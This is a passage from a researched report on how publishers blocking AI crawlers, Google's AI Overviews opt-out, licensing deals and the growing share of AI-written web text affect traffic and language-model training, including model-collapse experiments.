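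The loss is not clear after about 20 weeks, and outlets ranked below the hundred largest showed no loss. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocking publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them directly. They consider lost referrals a smaller factor because AI services sent few visitors before May 2024.

Their explanation has a timing problem. Most of the publishers blocked crawlers in mid-to-late 2023, when chatbots answered largely from training. Blocking a training crawler could hardly have made existing models mention a newspaper less within six weeks. Live web access might explain some of the loss, but few people used it at the time. Something else might have happened to the blocking sites in the same weeks. The researchers checked for other robots.txt changes and found none at 19 of the 24 blocking sites, but that doesn't rule out changes outside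 that file.

Lin (2026), cited by Liu, found that news sites fell in traffic rankings when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler but not when they blocked its training crawler. This is what one would expect if only live answers bring visitors.

The clearest evidence on what happens when publishers keep their pages out of live answers concerns Perplexity. Zhou and colleagues estimate that outlets that blocked its crawler lost 46 to 48 percent of the visits it had been sending them. Perplexity supplies a very small part of most publishers' traffic, so the total loss was slight. Perplexity still sent these outlets some visitors, perhaps because it could link to pages it found through other sources.

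Zhou and colleagues also estimate where the lost visits went. When 10 percent more of the outlets in a size group, weighted by their earlier search traffic, blocked Perplexity, the outlets in that group that didn't block it received about 52 percent more visits from it. The increase was 17 percent when outlets were grouped by reliability and 4 percent when they were grouped by political slant. The gains by size came almost entirely from the largest publishers, so when one large newspaper blocks Perplexity, it seems to help other large newspapers rather than small ones. The 52 percent figure may be too high, because large outlets blocked most often and may also have gained most as Perplexity grew.

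Blocking can't explain most of the increase in the concentration of Perplexity's referrals. Their Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) rose from about 0.026 to 0.059 by the end of 2025, equivalent to referrals being split equally among 17 sites instead of 38. The pool of outlets still open to Perplexity's crawler became only slightly more concentrated, so how Perplexity chose its sources, or what its users asked, must have mattered more.

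### Eleven weeks of free exit from AI Overviews

On August 31, 2026, Google introduced a setting that lets websites leave AI Overviews and keep their place in ordinary search. To test whether websites left, Liu compared about 22,000 sites that block at least one AI crawler with 180,000 that block none, assuming that sites already blocking AI crawlers would be more likely to leave.

Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu had to infer its use. If a site still ranks in Google's top ten for a search but the overview no longer cites it, the site may have opted out. For each of 129,057 American search terms, the data include two archived results pages from before August 31 and one from after. Overviews also drop sources for other reasons, so this method should overcount opt-outs.

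A second set of records lists each site's 50 most recent citations in overviews. A week after the setting became available, more than 99.5 percent of the 14,871 blocking sites with full records were still receiving citations. Overviews cite these sites often, so the figure is weak evidence about small ones.

The results pages cover smaller sites too, and run to mid-November. For sites that block Google-Extended, this is the share that no overview cited in each period:

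| Pages on which the site ranked | June 22 – July 26 | July 27 – August 30 | August 31 – October 4 | October 5 – November 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63.7% | 61.6% | 61.7% | 61.5% |
| 20 or more | 1.3% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.4% |

If many sites had left, the figures in the last two columns would be higher. The 2.4 percent is eight sites, and overviews cited six of them again in the next period.

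Liu also followed the same sites on the same search terms and compared blockers with non-blockers. With a limit on the weight of very large sites, the rate at which overviews cited Google-Extended blockers rose by 1.1 percentage points relative to non-blockers after August 31, from a starting rate of 43 percent. The rise may mean little, since blockers had been gaining slightly before the change, but if blockers had been leaving, the rate should have fallen.

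Without the limit, the estimated fall is 2.6 points, mainly from Amazon, PubMed Central and Reddit, though all three were still cited. Comparable sites that don't block Google-Extended, such as eBay and Quora, lost citations in the same weeks, and most of the large blockers had recovered by November, so Google probably changed how it chose sources.

Liu individually tracked 423 large sites that block AI crawlers, and Reuters was the only one whose citations in AI Overviews dropped to zero. Overviews cited Reuters on half of the results pages where it ranked in September and on none of the 108 where it ranked in November, although its search listings still had snippets. Reuters hasn't said whether it opted out.

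The one confirmed case is Zyppy, the search-marketing firm, which excluded its site from September 1 to 29. In Liu's data, overviews cited Zyppy on six of the ten pages where it ranked shortly before the exclusion and on none of seven during it. Zyppy reported that its links disappeared from overviews, even for searches where it still ranked first, and returned when it opted back in. One small site is enough to confirm that the setting works, but not that Liu's method would detect every opt-out. The method could easily miss an owner who excluded a single directory, for instance.

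Eleven weeks is also a short time for sites to adopt a new setting. Liu found that nearly 60 percent of the heavily cited sites that block GPTBot today did so within 90 days of its announcement, but only 25 to 30 percent of those that block Google-Extended acted that quickly. If the new setting spreads at the slower pace, and 20 percent of large blocking sites eventually use it, about 5 percent should have left by mid-November. Liu's upper limit for the 423 large sites is 1.3 percent, which rules out an eventual 20 percent at that pace but not an eventual 5 percent.

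Blocking a crawler doesn't always mean that a site's owner objects strongly to it. Nearly two-thirds of the sites that block Google-Extended use a standard Cloudflare file that an owner can switch on with one click. But Liu found no fall in citations even among the 3,014 publishers and news sites whose own staff wrote the blocking rule.

### Why a site might stay

In Liu's reading, a site that leaves loses its place in the overview to a competitor. This can keep every site in, even if all of them would prefer a web without overviews. In an invented example, six sites each receive ten visits from a search without an overview. An overview cuts this to six visits each, plus one extra visit for each of the three sites it cites. A cited site that leaves drops from seven visits to six, and another site takes its place. The sites would each get their ten visits back only if all six left together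 and Google had nothing else to draw on.

Owners may also be waiting to see what happens to others. Liu's tests can't distinguish between these explanations. The low take-up doesn't mean publishers are content with overviews, and it doesn't yet support some economic models' prediction that the best publishers will leave first.

### Lawsuits and regulators

Chegg, which sells homework help, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google in 2025, arguing that it required sites to supply content for its AI overviews in order to appear in search. A US district court dismissed both suits in 2026, and both companies have appealed. According to the headline of a Press Gazette report that Liu cites, the court dismissed Penske's suit because there was no formal bargain with Google. Neither company has withdrawn its sites as a whole from the overviews. Before August 31, overviews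 cited Penske's sites on 38 percent of the search pages where those sites ranked, and in October and November they did so on 43 percent.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on December 9, 2025, into whether Google used publishers' content for overviews without giving them a way to refuse. The new setting lets publishers refuse future use, but it doesn't settle whether Google broke the law before.

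The old condition may have harmed even publishers that stay voluntarily, because a publisher that couldn't realistically leave couldn't use the threat of leaving to demand payment. Liu has no data on payments. The CMA expects its order to strengthen publishers' negotiating position. According to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*, the order also requires clear attribution and data on how readers engage with publishers' material in AI features. That data could help publishers argue for a price, but the order doesn't require Google to pay. In *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), the CMA said it would wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures before deciding whether to act on fair terms for content.

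### Payment in place of visits

Some publishers block crawlers to sell access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild, The Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked those of other AI companies, which reflects licensing agreements. Text from such sites is missing from some companies' training corpora but not all.

Most of the sums paid for access are secret. Zhu puts OpenAI's agreement with Reddit at $60 million, although press reports in 2024 gave that figure for Reddit's agreement with Google. Perplexity shares revenue from its web browser, Comet, with publishers. It pays them when Comet users visit their sites, when an answer cites them, and when Comet's assistant uses their content to complete a task, according to Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*.

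Google has invited about a hundred publishers to a scheme that pays them when its AI answers draw on their work, according to trade-press reports from September 2026 cited by Liu. The publishers' names aren't public, but even if all of them were among the roughly 11,000 publishers and news sites in Liu's group of blockers, they would make up less than 1 percent of that group. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* warns that the licensing market is forming under conditions much like those that damaged journalism in the eras of search and social media.

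A publisher's bargaining power depends on how easily an engine can replace it. Perplexity's visits seem to have moved to other large outlets when some blocked it, which suggests that one newspaper's refusal has little effect. A publisher with unique material, or a group negotiating together, could ask for more. Other publishers have sued AI companies. Public Knowledge counted 48 such US cases by content owners, about a dozen of them from news publishers.

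Charging for each crawl could in principle extend payment to sites too small to negotiate. In July 2025 Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites unless the owner allowed them, and began testing a system called pay per crawl. When a crawler requests a page, the website's server replies with a price. The crawler can pay for the page or go without it, and Cloudflare passes the money to the site. Other schemes only state terms. Cloudflare's content signals let an owner specify whether a page may be used for search, for training or as input to an AI answer, and the Really Simple Licensing protocol adds licence terms to robots.txt. Digiday notes that crawlers can ignore both.

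The price a site would have to charge crawlers to make up for lost visits depends on how often they return. Suppose a site loses $40 a month in advertising income to generated answers, and a search company's crawler fetches each of its 200 pages once a month. The site would have to charge 20 cents per fetch to recover the loss. If the company instead paid each time a page contributed to an answer, and that happened 100,000 times a month, 0.04 cents per use would be enough. A charge per crawl therefore earns much more from engines that fetch pages afresh for each question than from a company that fetches a page once, stores it in an index and uses it in thousands of answers.

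## How much of the crawlable web is now written by AI

A training corpus can change even if no publisher blocks a crawler, because AI models now write part of what crawlers collect. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough estimate of that share in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), because AI-writing detectors are unreliable on short passages.

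By their estimate, about 24 percent of the remaining pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with about 2 percent at the end of 2021. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It varies a great deal by type of page:

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
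| On the least central sites | 27.5% |
| In English only | 32.8% |
| With no English | 17.0% |
| On .com addresses | 29.5% |
| On .org addresses | 14.6% |
| On .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| On .gov addresses | 5.8% |

A site is central if many other sites link to it, especially sites that themselves attract many links. The most central of the study's six groups has only about 900 sites, including WordPress, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The least central group contains 90 percent of all sites, mostly those of small businesses and local organizations, along with personal pages. The two least central groups hold about 70 percent of the pages and account for about 79 percent of the growth in AI text. Differences in language, length and type of address explain very little of the gap between central and other sites.

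People probably come across AI text less often than the 24 percent figure suggests, because central sites tend to get more visitors. A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests someone clicking links at random would find AI text on 16 to 21 percent of pages. Real readers don't click at random, so the range is only a guide.

### Correcting for detector errors

Detectors flag some human writing by mistake and miss some AI writing. In this invented example, a detector flags 5 percent of human pages and catches 70 percent of AI pages:

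| Per 1,000 pages (invented) | Early year | Late year |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with AI text | 20 | 300 |
| AI pages flagged | 14 | 210 |
| Human pages flagged | 49 | 35 |
| All pages flagged | 63 | 245 |

In the early year, the raw share is 6.3 percent, about three times the true share of 2 percent. In the late year, it is 24.5 percent, below the true share of 30 percent. Researchers can recover the true share if they know the false-positive rate (5 percent here) and the detection rate (70 percent). They subtract the false-positive rate from the raw share, then divide by the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. For the early year, that is (6.3 − 5) / (70 − 5), or 2 percent.

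Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction. They measured false positives on the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when hardly any web pages contained AI text, so almost every flag was a mistake. Their main detector, a free model from Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. To measure misses, they used texts they knew a model had written. In one collection, the detector caught 72 percent of the English texts but only 36 percent of those in other languages.

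In a check on 20,100 of the old pages, Pangram's commercial detector flagged two. It flagged none of the 1,593 pages in that sample that the free model had flagged, which is good evidence that those flags were errors.

Even after the correction, the estimate is more uncertain than the study's headline range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent suggests. A second detector did little better than chance on web pages, so the estimate depends almost entirely on Pangram's free model. The study also assumes that the detectors' error rates changed only once after 2021. If people have gradually picked up phrases from chatbots, the detector may now flag more human writing than it used to, and some of the apparent growth would be false. In a small trial that allowed the false-positive rate to drift over time, the final estimate fell to between 9 and 22 percent, depending on the amount of drift allowed, and the model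 fitted the data about as well.

### AI editing and quality

A page with AI text can be accurate and well written. Detectors recognize patterns of writing, which don't show whether anybody checked the facts. The 24 percent also includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot revised, and the study has no separate figure for pages that AI wrote from start to finish. In a test on essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model, Pangram's free detector flagged 94 percent. A plumber's list of services that a chatbot tidied up may therefore count the same as a page of invented medical advice.

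Some AI text is worse than the human writing around it. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) used detectors set to flag 1 percent of older articles, and these flagged over 5 percent of new English ones. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many promoted their subject or took one side of a controversy. AI may not be the cause of the lower quality, though, because people who add promotional articles to an encyclopedia may write poor ones without it.

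### Why other counts differ

Other estimates range from 9 to 50 percent, mainly because researchers count different things. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram's free detector on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl for their Pew Research Center essay, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers only newly published articles. Its sample contained 55,400 English articles and list-style pieces with publication dates, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Russell and colleagues, whom Visokay and colleagues also cite, examined 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers.

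| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, old and new, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, old and new, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, old and new, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mainly AI-generated, early 2026 | 50% |
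| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9% |

Studies of new pages give higher figures than studies of the whole crawl, which includes pages written before ChatGPT existed. The two Pew figures are consistent if about 29 percent of the English pages in the crawl date from after ChatGPT's release, since 35 percent of 29 percent is about 10 percent. But Pew found publication dates on only 10 to 15 percent of pages, and those pages may not be typical. Graphite's figure is higher still, perhaps because it covers articles and lists, which are especially easy to produce with a chatbot. Newspapers may publish less AI text because they have editors and reputations to protect, and Russell and colleagues found it mostly in small local papers.

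The gap between Pew's estimate for all English pages, 10 percent, and that of Visokay and colleagues, 33 percent, is harder to explain. Pew's figure is a raw count, but correcting it for missed AI text would raise it by only a few points. Pew also included very short pages and analysed all the text on a page, including menus. When Visokay and colleagues estimated what their detector would flag under similar conditions, they got 13 to 19 percent, still above Pew's figure. The teams may also have set different thresholds for flagging a page, since the same detector flagged about 1 percent of English pages from before ChatGPT for Pew and 4.5 percent for Visokay and colleagues.

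The studies also seem to disagree about the trend. Graphite found that AI's share of new articles reached 48 percent within two years of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found faster growth after January 2025. A steady share of new articles can still raise AI's share of all pages as new pages replace old ones, but that growth would slow over time. For example, if 10 percent of a crawl is AI text, and each year new pages, half of them AI-written, replace a random fifth of it, AI's share rises to 18 percent after one year and about 24 percent after two. The acceleration must therefore have another cause, such as more AI text on pages that aren't articles, or a change in detector errors.

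### AI-written pages in search results and answers

Most AI-generated articles don't appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers, according to TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*, which reports earlier research by Graphite. But there are so many that even a small proportion can fill a noticeable part of the results.

*DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) looked for whole websites whose text is mostly AI-generated. The study sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025, and such sites made up 13.6 percent of the sites it could classify in the results. For 44 percent of the questions, at least one of these sites appeared in the top ten. Bing ranked them only slightly lower than other sites. The true figures are probably higher, because the study's free detector completely missed test sites written by several models from 2026, including GPT-6 Sol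 and Claude Opus 5.5.

Answer engines cite AI-written pages too. *Synthetic Sources?* put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four engines. Pangram's commercial detector classed about 16 percent of the 19,154 cited pages with extractable text as AI-generated. The rate was 27.8 percent for Copilot, 14.7 for Gemini, 9.4 for Perplexity and 7.3 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's rate is somewhat too low because the calculation includes cited pages that the researchers couldn't read.

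These are some of the sites that supplied the AI-written pages:

| Site | Pages flagged | Pages checked |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability Directory (five sections) | 99 | 99 |
| IERE | 62 | 62 |
| Reddit | 61 | 520 |
| PubMed Central | 44 | 1,078 |
| Biology Insights | 41 | 41 |
| The Times of India | 35 | 78 |
| Factually | 28 | 28 |
| Wikipedia | 15 | 1,180 |

On several of these sites, the detector flagged every page that an engine had cited. But most of the AI-written pages came from sites that supplied only a few each, so blocking the sites with the most would remove only a minority of the pages. An AI-written source isn't always a bad one. PubMed Central, an archive of scientific papers, is also on the list, and its flagged pages may be sound research that scientists wrote up with a chatbot's help.

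The 16 percent figure may be too low. When the researchers tested the detector on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, it missed about 31 percent. The audit also can't show whether answer engines favour AI-written pages, because it didn't include ordinary search results for the same questions. The 16 percent figure is below the 33 percent that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English pages, which suggests that the engines avoid AI text, but it is above Pew's 10 percent, which suggests the opposite.

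When an engine cites such a page, its answer relies on text that another model wrote. The website Factually, for example, calls itself an "AI-powered research tool", and Copilot cited it more than any other AI-written source in its answers about politics. Citing AI-written pages can make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose a model gives the wrong safe dose for a supplement, and three websites use that model to write their guides. An answer engine that looks up the dose finds three pages that agree and cites them all. The reader sees three sources, but the dose in each came from the same model, with no independent check. Crawlers also collect the three pages, so later models may learn the same mistake.

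### Text added and text lost

AI's share of a training corpus can rise because people add AI text or because human text disappears. Suppose a crawl contains 76 human pages and site owners add 24 AI pages. AI's share rises from zero to 24 percent without any loss of human text. Now suppose a crawl contains 152 human pages and 24 AI pages, and half the human pages disappear. AI's share rises from 14 to 24 percent.

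The measurements above are evidence that people have added a great deal of AI text to the web, since it was rare before 2022 and could not otherwise have reached a share of 24 percent. They are much weaker evidence about how much human text people have withdrawn or never written. Each snapshot covers only part of the web, so new AI pages can replace human pages in the snapshot even if the human pages are still online. Common Crawl also misses sites that block its crawler, and reputable news sites block most often, so AI's share of the archive may be higher than its share of the web.

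Both changes happen at once when a site replaces its writers with a model. He and colleagues compared pages from before and after ChatGPT's release on 34,172 sites. On 14 percent of the sites, the newer pages looked markedly more like AI text. When they shuffled the dates at random, only 1 percent of sites showed that pattern. One site about employee benefits kept the same author name and subjects, but its later posts were shorter and more formulaic.

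None of these studies shows that answer engines caused the growth in AI text. The growth began in 2023, before Google launched AI Overviews or ChatGPT could search the web for most users, and cheap writing tools are enough to explain it. Growth sped up as answer engines spread, but models also improved in those years.

Answer engines could make some AI text less profitable. He and colleagues found a clear financial motive behind 80 percent of the mostly AI-written sites in their Common Crawl sample, compared with 60 percent of other sites. The AI-written sites were also less likely to offer subscriptions or newsletters, which suggests that they earn money from people who visit once. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and held over 290,000 posts, with each site covering a narrow subject such as eggs. If people get the boiling time for an egg from an answer engine, such a site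 loses their visits and the ad revenue. But companies that want engines to recommend their products have a reason to publish more AI text, and no study has measured which effect is larger.

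## Training experiments: what a changed corpus does to models

AI text now appears on about 24 percent of crawlable pages, while some publishers are withholding human text. To test whether either change makes models worse, researchers train models on different collections of text and compare the results. Most use small models because training a large one even once is very expensive.

### How model collapse works

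Model collapse begins with sampling. A model generates a limited number of pages, which may by chance leave out a rare subject. A second model trained only on those pages can't learn about that subject, so its pages leave it out too.

Suppose one of 1,000 human-written pages is about a rare disease. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new pages. The chance that none of them covers the disease is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. Each later model trains only on the previous model's pages and writes another 1,000.

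| Generation (invented example) | Chance that a subject on 1 page in 1,000 has disappeared | Chance that a subject on 10 pages in 1,000 has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

A subject that disappears can't return, because later models have no text about it to learn from. If the rare disease survives ten generations, it appears on an average of about six pages, so the text is distorted even then. Real models add further errors because they have limited capacity and learn imperfectly, and later models learn those errors as if they were true.

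The term "model collapse" comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, when its output bears little resemblance to the original text and is much less varied.

Their main language experiment used OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). They first trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they had it continue short passages from the collection and trained the next model on what it wrote. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 over successive models. When they mixed in a random 10 percent of the original text each time, performance fell only slightly.

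In one example, the first model answered a prompt about medieval church towers by writing about architecture. By the ninth generation, the answer had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers suspected that repetitive text was causing the decline, but discouraging repetition made the models perform even worse.

### Adding AI text to human text

The experiment without original text represents the web poorly, because human pages don't disappear whenever a company releases a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the old text with model-written text and adding model-written text to it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set of stories as large as the original set.

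When the new stories replaced the old ones, each generation of models predicted the test stories less well than the last. Error stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones. The larger amount of text doesn't fully explain the difference, since models trained on an equally large set of purely new stories still got worse, though more slowly. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories in simple language, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the variety of human writing survives.

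Gerstgrasser and colleagues also studied a simple mathematical case, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Every generation adds a new error. If the data accumulate, the data from generation *i* make up only 1/*i* of the total, so their contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. These are the approximate errors relative to the first model:

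| Generation | New data replace old, same amount | New data replace old, growing amount | New data added to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The error is therefore bounded when data accumulate, but it can still be 64 percent higher than at the start. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also cites evidence that models trained on accumulated data do worse than models trained only on real data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with pictures of faces, error rose slowly even when they kept the old pictures. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses.

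Whether such a result counts as collapse depends on the definition. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence that adding data avoids collapse.

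Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely. In a simplified model where new data always replace old data, the number of generations before all variety disappears grows in proportion to the amount of data. They estimate that with as much text as people have published, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But rare subjects can disappear much sooner, as in the disease example. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some of this loss, and say nobody knows how much or how fast. Some of them also worked on Gerstgrasser's study, so the two papers aren't independent.

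### Realistic mixtures and filters

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) tested mixtures closer to the current web. It trained successive models on clinical text that was 25, 50 or 75 percent real, and measured the gap between a model's confidence in AI-written text and its ability on real clinical text. The gap was 7.7-fold with 25 percent real text, 6.2-fold with 50 percent and 5.1-fold with 75 percent. More real text narrowed the gap, but it was still large when AI text made up a quarter of the mixture, about its present share of crawlable pages.

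The comparison with the web is loose, because people select and edit much of what they publish and often give a chatbot new information to write up. The AI text online also comes from many models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In such a network, a model can learn entirely from AI text without collapsing if that text comes from a model with stable sources of data, but it collapses if it learns from unstable sources, even indirectly.

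Larger models may be no less prone to collapse than small ones. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which increasing the size of the model or its dataset made collapse worse. Most experiments use small models, so their results could understate the problem as well as overstate it.

Companies can also filter the text they collect. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how Hugging Face filtered 96 Common Crawl snapshots down to FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Three of the filters removed pages with many repeated lines, very short lines or few lines ending in punctuation. Together they cut about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average test scores of models trained on the remaining text by about 1 percent. Another filter kept only educational pages, about a tenth of the corpus. Models trained on those pages scored 37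 percent instead of 33 on a broad test of academic knowledge, and 57 percent instead of 46 on science questions. Better selection can make up for a decline in the average web page if enough good pages remain.

None of those filters was designed to detect AI text. Using a detector called Binoculars, *GEM* (2026) estimates that AI text made up less than 0.5 percent of its corpus after ordinary filtering. But when Visokay and colleagues tested a version of Binoculars on texts in languages other than English, it caught only about 15 percent of the AI-written ones. The true share in *GEM*'s corpus could therefore be higher, especially if the corpus includes many languages.

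Poor text may also do less harm than developers assume. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models trained on an unfiltered pool of web text outperformed those trained on any filtered version, but only when the models were large enough and trained for long enough. The experiment covers poor web text in general, so it doesn't show the effect of AI-written pages alone.

### Older and newer snapshots

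If the web had become much worse as training material, models trained on recent crawls should do worse than models trained on old ones. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, provide a useful comparison, although they built their models to study financial forecasting. They trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each learned from about 100 billion tokens of educational pages crawled in its year. These are some of the scores before the models received training in following instructions:

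| Year of crawl | Easier science questions | Harder science questions | Completing everyday descriptions | Physical common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 67.2% | 34.6% | 48.8% | 69.8% |
| 2018 | 68.7% | 38.3% | 51.8% | 71.0% |
| 2022 | 68.7% | 36.8% | 52.7% | 71.7% |
| 2023 | 70.0% | 39.8% | 53.6% | 71.8% |
| 2024 | 71.6% | 40.2% | 54.6% | 71.3% |

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, three of the four scores rose slightly, while the score for physical common sense barely changed. The spread of AI text had evidently not done much harm to these general skills by 2024. The 2013 model was also only a few points behind, so a company that lost access to new text could still teach a model general skills from an old archive.

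The comparison has several limits. The educational filter may have removed much of the poor AI text. A page crawled in 2024 may date from 2005, so even the newest corpus contains much old writing. AI text was also less common then. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that it appeared on about 11 percent of pages in January 2025, less than half its share in August 2026. These small models did no better than guessing on the broad test of academic knowledge, so the study can't show whether such knowledge declined.

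Old archives also go out of date. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained 411-million-parameter models on separate years of three web corpora. They tested each model on text from other years and compared it with a model trained on text from the test year. Models did worse the further the test year was from their training year, and they did worse on later text than on earlier text.

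AI text can't explain all of that change. Phrases typical of chatbots, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", became much more common after 2022, but web text had been changing since 2013. One large shift came in 2017, when Common Crawl began to cover more sites. The study can't show whether newer text is better or worse for training overall, because it compares every model with one trained on the test year's text.

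### Removing the sites that opted out

A corpus can also get worse because human text is missing. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment on this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb's educational pages. One model's corpus included every site. For another, they removed all text from sites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages collected before the block, which cut 8 percent of the tokens. For a third, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut about 4 percent more.

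| Training corpus (100 billion tokens) | Average of ten general tests | Average without Winogrande |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 42.5% | 41.4% |
| Without sites that opted out | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| Also without news publishers | 42.6% | 41.4% |

The three models did equally well on average. The last column leaves out Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, because its scores varied by more than five points and affected the averages. Leaving it out barely changes the result. However, the model trained without the opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on questions with deliberately falsified facts.

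Medicine was the clearest exception. Fan and colleagues took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the opted-out sites and trained it on another 100 billion. In some versions, this last stage included opted-out sites on one subject:

| Test | No opted-out sites | Medical sites added | News sites added | Maths and science sites added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from biomedical research | 61.4% | 63.0% | 61.2% | 61.6% |
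| Public health and science claims | 44.5% | 46.9% | 44.7% | 45.6% |
| Facts from Reuters articles | 65.1% | 65.1% | 64.6% | 65.3% |

Adding nine medical sites, including WebMD and JAMA Network, raised the two relevant scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points. These gains are modest, and they weren't clear in a shorter version of the experiment with 100 billion total tokens. Adding ten news sites made no difference, perhaps partly because they supplied only about 1 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion from the medical sites.

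Fan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 factual questions from New York Times articles. After 100 billion tokens, the model trained on all sites answered 28.9 percent correctly, and the one trained without opted-out sites answered 27.5 percent. They conclude that a model loses some specific knowledge when those sites are removed. But guessing would score 25 percent, and a difference of 1.4 points on 1,000 questions could easily be due to chance. In the longer experiment, adding news sites made no difference. The questions were also a weak test of knowledge found only in the newspaper, since the much larger DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.7 percent correctly without seeing the articles.

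Copies may be the main reason removing publishers did so little damage. Passages matching New York Times pages appeared in 0.354 percent of documents in the full corpus and still in 0.267 percent after the opted-out sites were removed, because blogs and other outlets had republished the text. Those copies would not exist if the newspaper had never written the articles, so the experiment, which tests the effect of publishers blocking crawlers, probably understates the damage if they stopped publishing.

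Blocking has also increased since January 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that by August 2025, sites had blocked pages that supplied more than a fifth of the older text in the same educational corpus, though their counting method may have been different. No one appears to have replicated Fan and colleagues' comparison. The closest follow-up is *Apertus* (2025), which describes open models whose developers removed opted-out sites from all past crawls before training. The removal cut a larger share of the English text than of the text in other languages.

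### Other sources of training text

AI companies can supplement what their crawlers collect by licensing archives. OpenAI announced partnerships with the publishers Axel Springer in 2023 and Condé Nast in 2024. Licences can restore text that crawlers can't reach, but mostly from publishers large enough to negotiate.

Companies also produce synthetic data on purpose. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) builds on earlier evidence that training on web pages rewritten by fairly small models can improve test scores. Because these models work from existing pages, unlike the later generations in a collapse experiment, much of the human-written information can survive. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) checked whether rewriting pages lets test questions leak into the training text, which would inflate scores. In the worst case, only 0.057 percent of the rewritten documents overlapped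 with a test.

Reinforcement learning needs less written text. A model attempts a problem, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes successful approaches more likely. This works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning about a hospital's accounts, but it can't give the model accounts that nobody has published.

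Some companies may also have trained models on paywalled text. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested OpenAI's models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that had no licensing agreement with OpenAI. They showed a model a real paragraph beside three AI-written paraphrases and asked it to pick the original. They compared the model's results for books published before its training data ended with its results for books published afterwards.

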